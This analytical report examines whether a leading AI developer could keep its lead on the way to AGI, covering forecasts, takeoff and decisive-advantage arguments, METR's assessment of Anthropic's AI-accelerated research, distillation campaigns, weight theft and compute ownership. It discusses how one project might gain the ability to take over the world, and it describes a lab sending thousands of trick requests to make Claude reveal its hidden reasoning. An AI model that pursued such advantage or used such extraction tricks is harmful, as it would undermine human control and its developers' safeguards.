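Differences in definition explain only part of the spread. Matching the best human experts is in one way a higher standard than beating the 90th-percentile professional, yet the AI Futures Project gives it a substantial chance of happening before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires success in every occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay its date by years. But the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The surveys also predate METR's findings about Anthropic, which the AI Futures Project used in its update.

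The short forecasts have also been unstable. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Less than a year later, the group again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

If AGI is decades away, knowing who leads in late 2026 barely helps predict who will build it. If it arrives in the middle of 2027, today's order matters much more, but the leader could still be overtaken. If changes of leader came at random at the past rate, the chance of seven months passing without one would be only about 10%. The leader could also lose first place and regain it before AGI arrives, as OpenAI often has regained it in the past.

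The past rate may be a poor guide, though. It is based on a dozen changes of leader among three companies, some by tiny margins. It also depends on what companies choose to release. A developer that kept its best model for its own research could stay ahead for a year without the public rankings showing it.

Faster progress could make the lead change hands more often or less often. Up to June 2026, first place passed to another developer about once for every four points the record rose. If that relationship holds, doubling the speed of progress would double the number of changes per year. But if only the leader sped up, because it was using its own best AI for research and its rivals were not, changes would become less frequent, and a developer only a few weeks ahead might never be overtaken.

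### How long a new developer needs

The companies competing at the time of AGI may not be the ones competing now. Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest recent case of a newcomer reaching the frontier. Musk founded it in March 2023, and 28 months later, in July 2025, its Grok 4 model scored 146.9 on Epoch's index, 0.6 points behind the record. One of the world's largest collections of AI chips helped xAI get there.

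xAI evidently found it easier to reach the frontier with Grok 4 than to stay there. GPT-5 raised the record by two and a half points within a month, and when Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, it was almost nine points behind. That gap was larger than the six points between Grok-2 and the record in December 2024.

Reaching first place has taken longer. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it first led about three years later, in February 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025. Seventeen months later, its Inkling-Small model had reached the level of GPT-5, then 11 months old.

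A company founded at the end of 2026 that matched xAI's pace would reach the frontier in the spring of 2029. That would be too late under the AI Futures Project's forecast and Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI, but more than three years before Metaculus's date for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are late enough that the company that builds AGI might not have been founded yet.

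## Does AI that does AI research widen the lead?

If AI systems took over AI research and made progress ten times faster, a laboratory with a four-month lead could do more than three years of work at today's pace before its closest rival reached the same point. But the rival would be using AI for its research too, so the size of the lead depends on when the rival speeds up and by how much.

### When one project finishes before the next begins

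In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next. If takeoff lasts two weeks and the second project is three months behind, the first finishes before the second begins, even if its lead doesn't grow. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects go through nearly all of it at the same time. In earlier technology races, including those for nuclear weapons and satellites, Bostrom found that the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. He concluded that a takeoff of days or weeks would probably leave one project alone in the lead, that one lasting decades probably wouldn't, and that either outcome was possible in between.

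Bostrom also describes a "crossover", the point after which an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the chapter, KatjaGrace (2014) pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from outside the project. This suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast, so the leader could pull away only once its own AI was contributing most of the improvement. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that very fast changes could let one project dominate, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI would differ from other technologies.

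### Whether growth would stay inside one project

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued about this in 2008 on their shared blog. Yudkowsky thought a small project could overtake the whole world, because an AI that redesigned itself would become better at redesigning itself, which no earlier technology could do. He also thought a few insights might be enough, since human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have been to the moon. He argued that a project with such an AI would have little need to trade with anyone. A commenter in KatjaGrace's discussion later compared a superintelligence to a large island whose internal trade is invisible to the outside economy.

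Hanson expected growth to speed up everywhere at once. In his view, capability consists mostly of a great many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and no single group can produce more than a few of them. Farming and industry each made the economy grow many times faster, but no one farm or factory took over the world, because each depended on what others made and learned. A project that refused to trade with outsiders would fall behind projects that traded.

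Hanson has been right so far that the best models would need enormous amounts of data and computing power rather than one clever idea. Yudkowsky was closer on generality, since a single general model now does work that Hanson expected a market of specialised tools to do. Their main disagreement is about a period when AI does most of the research, and it is still unresolved because people did most of the research until recently.

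### Kokotajlo's case for a slow takeoff with one winner

Bostrom's argument suggests that several projects would share a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), who later founded the AI Futures Project, disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He assumed that the future would be like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, he put the chance that one project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more.

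He started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. But if everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage, and a company might achieve that.

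Kokotajlo often heard the objection that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which every project can use all public innovations as well as its own private ones. The project with the most private innovations is then ahead, even if they are a small share of all innovations. Suppose the leader makes ten private innovations a month and its closest rival makes eight. After a year the leader has 24 more than the rival, no matter how many the rest of the world publishes.

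Those 24 innovations may not give the leader much of an advantage, however. If the rest of the world publishes 200 innovations a month, the rival gains 208 a month and needs less than four days to gain another 24. If nobody publishes anything, the rival needs three months. In this model, therefore, the leader has a substantial lead only if developers keep most of the important advances secret.

Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition and live on investors' money. He also thought spying wouldn't get 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales cut the lead to six months. He compares that to 15 to 150 years of the industrial revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster,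 six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and would reach his 30-year mark only at 60 times or more.

A bigger problem, which Kokotajlo acknowledged in a later review of his post, is that leads get shorter in calendar time when progress speeds up for everyone. If a rival would need a year to redo the leader's work at today's pace, it would need about five weeks at ten times the pace. The leader would get as much done in those five weeks as it now does in a year, so it would be no further ahead than before.

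### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leader and its closest rival both improve by 15 points a year, close to the recent pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the rival is four months, or 5 points, behind. The table shows how the gap would change over the next year if AI doubled the pace of one or both companies.

| Who speeds up | Gap after a year | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
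| Neither | 5 points | 4 months | 4 months |
| Only the leader | 20 points | 8 months | 16 months |
| The leader now, the rival four months later | 10 points | 4 months | 4 months |
| Both now | 5 points | 2 months | 2 months |

If only the leader speeds up, it gains 30 points while the rival gains 15, so its lead grows from 5 points to 20. The rival would need 16 months at its own pace to gain those 20 points. The calendar lag is only eight months, because the leader covered them twice as fast.

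If the rival doubles its pace four months after the leader does, the gap grows by 5 points to 10 and then stays there. At the new pace, 10 points take four months, so the rival is still four months behind. This would happen if each company's speed depended on its own AI, because the rival would speed up at the same level the leader did.

If both companies double their pace at the same time, perhaps because both can buy the same AI tools, the lag falls to two months. Kokotajlo overlooked this effect in his original argument.

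A constant lag could still be very dangerous for the rival. If the leader's pace rose to 150 points a year, a four-month lag would amount to 50 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and the record of November 2026. The leader could therefore get far ahead for a while even if its rivals also automate AI research, but this requires progress to become very fast and rivals to speed up only after they reach the leader's level by themselves.

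### Whether software progress can feed on itself

For a doubling to become a tenfold increase, each improvement in AI would have to make the next one come sooner, even though the easiest discoveries usually come first.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when this would happen if the number of chips stayed the same. By software they mean everything else that makes AI better, such as training methods and network designs. Their condition depends on one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. In symbols, with S for the level of software and I for all the research effort so far:

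S ∝ I^r

Once AI does the research, better software also means more research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. When software doubles, research therefore goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one did. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives the time it takes:

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

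If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so automating research produces a burst of progress that fades. If a rival went through the same burst four months later, the gap would then shrink again as the leader slowed down.

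Eth and Davidson concluded from past rates of progress in several areas of software that r could well be above 1, though their estimates also allow values below 1. The data are hard to interpret because companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so some of the progress that seems to have come from more research may have come from more compute.

The main objection is that AI researchers can think of new training methods very quickly but need chips to test them. With a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, most of them would be waiting for results.

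Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their first model implied that labour can easily replace compute, which would allow software progress to keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. Their second model, which accounted for experiments having to grow with the best AI models, implied that labour and compute are complements, so a company with too little of one gains little from more of the other. Data from four companies over ten years aren't enough to settle which model is right. If the second is right, automated research will help a company with plenty of chips much more than one with few.

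### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence about what is happening inside a leading company. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a small number of requests.

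METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this mainly on scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which grew 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was less certain of the overall figure and wouldn't have been surprised if it were really 1.3 or 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

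Unreleased models raised the figure. METR saw results for three of them, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic published a figure of about 1.7 in the document that accompanied its Haiku 5.5 model. thezvi pointed out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

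#### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace rose from 15 points a year to 30, for example, AI would account for about 12 of the extra 15 points. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and did little on its own, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

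Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate in informal polls, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

Other measures of individual productivity are also higher. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that eight times as much code of the same quality would make a researcher more than twice as productive overall, but this is a personal view that some colleagues at METR dispute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes even a fourfold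 gain as very unlikely, if that means AI helps as much as giving every technical employee four hours of work for each hour they now have.

If the employees are even half right, a large gain in their productivity has produced a much smaller gain in the pace of progress. Whitfill and Wu's second model would predict this, since the employees got faster without a matching increase in chips. But the polls may be wrong. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

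#### What could be wrong with the estimate

The benchmarks measure tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic may have improved less at messier work. Its progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. But METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that the index sometimes understates improvements in real use.

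Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on missing evidence, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Even the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them.

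Anthropic's earlier statements give some reason to take the higher figures seriously. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in a private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning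 threshold.

### Whether other developers are speeding up too

METR examined only Anthropic, so its estimate shows that one of the leading companies has accelerated but doesn't show that Anthropic's lead will grow. The fall from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included could mean that the others have sped up less. It could also mean that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with OpenAI, which held first place for most of the earlier period. METR also had no access to other companies' unreleased models, so it may have missed some of their progress.

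Public scores don't suggest that Anthropic has pulled ahead of OpenAI. If the two had been level in October 2025 and only Anthropic had then doubled its pace of improvement, it would have led by about 15 points on Epoch's index a year later. Instead, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the index within weeks of Fable's release. Anthropic started behind, but that would explain the whole difference only if it had been a full year behind. Either company may have a larger lead in unreleased models.

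The highest score on the index shows a similar pattern for the frontier as a whole. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it rose about 1.5 times as fast as usual, but much of the speedup depends on a single release. Up to September, the pace was hardly faster than usual.

OpenAI says AI is speeding up its own research. In September it announced an automated "research intern" that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Also in September, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development under human supervision. Each company chose its own definitions, so these claims don't show which is ahead.

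GPT-6.2 Astra's "High" rating for self-improvement is further evidence that OpenAI has AI systems of its own that do useful research, but it doesn't measure how much faster the company is progressing. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the next rating, "Critical", required fully automated research, shown either by an AI better than human research scientists or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.

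The evidence about Google is thinner. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its coding system AlphaEvolve had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google's recovery between July and October 2026 shows that it could still keep up with the others, but not whether automating AI research was the reason.

So Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, seem to be using AI in similar ways and at roughly the same time. This fits the last two rows of the table better than the row in which only the leader speeds up. The two companies' lead over second-tier and open-weight developers could well be growing, since those developers have weaker models and often fewer chips, but there is no comparable study of them. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's models. But xAI's July model was well behind the leader, so using AI for research doesn't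 seem to be enough to keep a company at the frontier.

Developers with weaker models can also pay to use stronger ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined models that are already public, so some of the abilities that speed up AI research are for sale. Outsiders can't buy a leader's newest internal model or the leader's knowledge of how best to use it.

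Anthropic evidently thinks that knowing what caused its acceleration would help its rivals. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company withheld the causes partly because they were commercially sensitive and partly because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, some of Anthropic's advantage comes from methods that other companies could use if they learned them, and that part will last only as long as Anthropic can keep the methods secret.

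## Can the leader stop others from copying its advances?

Rivals have copied most of the big advances in AI within months of seeing them. They have learned from published papers, former employees, the leader's own products and, occasionally, leaked files. Most of these sources depend on what the leader chose to publish or sell, so a leader could cut off several of them, but only by giving up income.

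### Papers, staff and clues from products

General ideas spread fastest through papers. Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and other companies were free to build on it. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army research scientist, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that such ideas now reach rivals within months or even weeks. He contrasts them with nuclear weapons, whose physics has been in textbooks for most of a century. Only nine countries have built a bomb, because governments can control enriched uranium. But his examples are ideas that companies chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of how fast a secret one would spread.

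People who change employers take knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. This can help the new employer from the first week, though each person usually knows only part of the work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral. Researchers also move to the leading companies, which pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. DeepSeek apparently didn't need many people with American experience to build R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. Nearly all of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China.

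A new product also shows rivals that something is possible, which makes it worth spending money to find out how. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited information. Even with such clues, rivals still need to run experiments. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind Z.ai, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. And a rival that knew the whole method on release day might still need three months to train its own model.

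### From o1 to DeepSeek R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which had learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Rivals already had some idea of what was coming. OpenAI had published research on rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing work on using more compute when answering, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

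In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It then built R1 from V3 and released it on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview came out. R1 wasn't quite as good, but the updated version released in May 2025 was. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1.

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from training on it. This delayed competitors by a few months at most. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper about its methods, and other Chinese companies released competitive models within months.

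People disagree about how much DeepSeek worked out for itself. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek created R1 through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve R1.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3. But the list includes Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out more than five months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. It doesn't include o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released before R1. DeepSeek may well have trained on the outputs of American models, but the list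 isn't evidence that it got its reasoning method that way.

### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a rival's model usually goes through these steps:

1. It collects or writes a large number of prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing faults in software.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers, including the reasoning if it can get it.
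3. It throws out the bad answers.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", to predict the remaining answers one fragment at a time.
5. It often continues with reinforcement learning.

The teacher can also help with the last step by writing practice tasks or grading the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader.

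The word originally meant something narrower. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces it to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible output. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for the next fragment x, and q(x) is the student's, training makes this sum as small as possible:

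loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

A rival that pays for access normally sees only the fragment the teacher wrote, not all the probabilities, so it trains the student to make −log q(x) small for that fragment. Averaged over enough answers, this has much the same effect as training on all the probabilities, which is one reason distillers want so many answers.

When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models from Alibaba, the results depended heavily on the size of the smaller model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI thinks distillation might let a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less compute, but doubts that it could make up for a tenfold shortfall. The evidence is thin, and the saving varies a lot between benchmarks.

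The student doesn't get the teacher's weights or the methods that produced them. It tends to be worse at recalling facts, and it may do well on the tests its developer had in mind without matching the teacher at other work. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues that reasoning well in many settings also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so the student's developer still has to build the practice tasks and the software to run them.

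Distillation doesn't transfer a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own experiments that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations contain little about those subjects.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had disguised their access by going through other companies. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

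Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

Anthropic's largest accusation is against Alibaba. In June, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September, its count for May to July had reached 151 million. Anthropic says Alibaba used the exchanges to train three generations of Qwen and switched to other accounts after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000.

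The number of exchanges is hard to interpret unless we know how much text they contained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens per exchange. The last column of the table applies that average to all four companies, though their exchanges may have been much longer or shorter.

| Developer accused | Exchanges Anthropic reported | Rough number of tokens |
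|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.2 trillion |

A developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, so three of the four would have had more than enough to make a difference. DeepSeek's total looks too small to explain much of its progress, unless it used Claude mainly for grading or took more data from other companies.

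Nobody outside these companies knows how much better the resulting models became. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described the gains as "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. The US agencies called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies wanted the data very much but don't establish how well they would have done without it.

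*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)* argues instead that outputs from frontier models are not the main cause of Chinese progress, and that losing them would not slow that progress much. It does accept that they are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason.

The accused companies have mostly said little, but in July Moonshot employee Randy Xian responded after a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Xian said that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who objected that the government had given no evidence and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

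Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers from the beginning, but it could still have added them near the end of training. MiniMax's alleged switch shows how quickly a company could start collecting such answers. Moonshot may also have had more time than Xian said, since Cloutier and colleagues' figures put Fable's release in early June, about five weeks before K3's.

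*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is also common outside China. Thinking Machines, an American company, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Distillation works equally well whether or not it is fair, and the leaders have evidently struggled to prevent it.

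### Stolen weights and methods

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its capability at once, without having to distil it. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked, and outside programmers produced improved and smaller versions within weeks. LLaMA was small enough for hobbyists to work with, but a thief would need a great many chips to make much use of a current frontier model.

Stolen weights also go out of date, and faster research would make this happen sooner. They let the thief match the leader on the day of the theft, but don't include the training code or the experience needed to make the next model. Stolen methods might remain useful for longer, but the thief's engineers would have to learn to use them while the leader kept improving its own. Stealing weights repeatedly, or using the stolen model for research, could keep the thief closer.

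### Renting the leader's best researcher

A rival can benefit from a leader's model without copying it, by paying to use it for research. Suppose the leader uses one model to help build a second, uses the second to help build a third, and then sells access to the third. A rival could use the third to build a fourth without having paid to develop the second or third. It would reach the frontier for far less money than the leader spent, and perhaps overtake the leader. Automating AI research might then help followers more than leaders.

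Some companies may already be using the leaders' models to help develop their own, on a small scale. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure, its reinforcement-learning tasks and new model designs. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software development. The leaders' terms of service forbid much of this, but they won't deter a company that uses thousands of false accounts to hide its identity.

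A rival that rents the third model is still behind the leader. The leader starts work on the fourth with the third model's weights, the code that trained it and a record of what failed. The rival has its own weaker model and must rediscover the rest, though the rented model is a strong help. The leader has usually been using the third model for months already, and can run more copies of it if it has more chips. A follower without better ideas or more compute is therefore more likely to stay close behind cheaply than to take the lead. Even that would undermine the claim that others can't copy the leader's advances.

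### What it costs to keep the best model private

The leader could keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker general model, a strong model that does only one kind of work, or finished products such as software. It could instead sell access to the best model but limit each customer's use, which would make it hard to run thousands of AI researchers on it.

Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't open to the public. This doesn't settle whether restricting access prevents copying, because a rival could learn a lot from Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, without access to Mythos itself.

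Withholding a model entirely would be expensive. Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it released its coding tool Claude Code in May 2025, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic kept its best model private for four months and lost a fifth of its sales on $65 billion a year (an invented share), it would lose about $4.3 billion, which it could have spent on chips and researchers. Investors might cover the loss for a few years, as they have for other AI companies, but this would get harder if AI made the economy grow very quickly and competitors that sold their best models grew with it.

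The leader would also lose users and what it learns from them. Customers find faults that a company's own staff miss, and some build their business around whichever model they use. Chinese laboratories buy records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, which gives some idea of what this information is worth. Anthropic would get far fewer such conversations from a model that only its employees could use.

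How much the leader loses by withholding its newest model depends on the size of its lead. A company that is a year ahead can hide that model and still sell the best one on the market, but if it is three weeks ahead, customers can soon get something better from a competitor. In late 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic matching each other's models within weeks, a company that withheld its best model for long would give up a lot of business to protect a small lead.

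Followers would also have other models to distill from. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so developers have less need for Claude or GPT. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to the leaders' models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for big companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. But an open-weight model can't pass on a skill that only the leader's private model has. Followers would have to develop that skill themselves or wait until someone sold or published it.

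### Whether secrecy has grown

The leading companies now try to hide information that anyone could once have collected from their products. OpenAI and Anthropic limit access to some models and try, with only partial success, to keep users from seeing their models' full reasoning. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different trick to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. US agencies now recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to users suspected of distilling their models.

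Some developers have also become less willing to publish weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Alibaba has moved the same way. Baidu moved the other way in 2025, when it abandoned its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

Companies give both commercial and safety reasons for keeping their methods secret, and the two are hard to separate. Secrecy protects the leader's profits, and it may also stop a less careful company from going faster. Anthropic gave both reasons for its cuts to METR's report, according to ETV Bharat.

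So far, greater secrecy hasn't stopped capabilities from spreading once a product is on sale. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were only about a month further behind in 2026 than in late 2025. Secrecy is more likely to protect a research method that never appears in a product, such as whatever has made Anthropic's research faster, because rivals can't buy access to it or study how it behaves.

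## Does control of computing power decide the race?

A rival that copied all the leader's methods would still need chips to use them. No developer has close to half of the world's AI compute, so the leader can't shut out its rivals by holding most of the chips. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the only companies to have held first place since GPT-4, are probably also the three developers with the most compute.

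### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Some AI chips are much faster than others, so Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of work. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share came from chips it designed itself.

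OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta have their own AI laboratories, but these get only part of their parent company's chips. About half of Google's chips go to its cloud business, and both companies use a great many to choose which adverts and posts people see.

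The ranking by use therefore differs from the ranking by ownership. The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
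| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These five developers used about 6.1 million chips. Chips take weeks or months to install, so only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million sold were probably running by then. The five therefore used between 38% and 51% of the running chips, and OpenAI used 10% to 15%. The rest of the world's chips run smaller companies' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and AI for biology, robotics and video.

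But the largest developers' share of compute is growing. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI, which describes its estimates as tentative, considers a scenario where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Within five years they would have about 80%. If both grew equally fast from their 2025 levels, OpenAI alone would then have about 47%, so it would need to grow only slightly faster than Anthropic to hold a majority.

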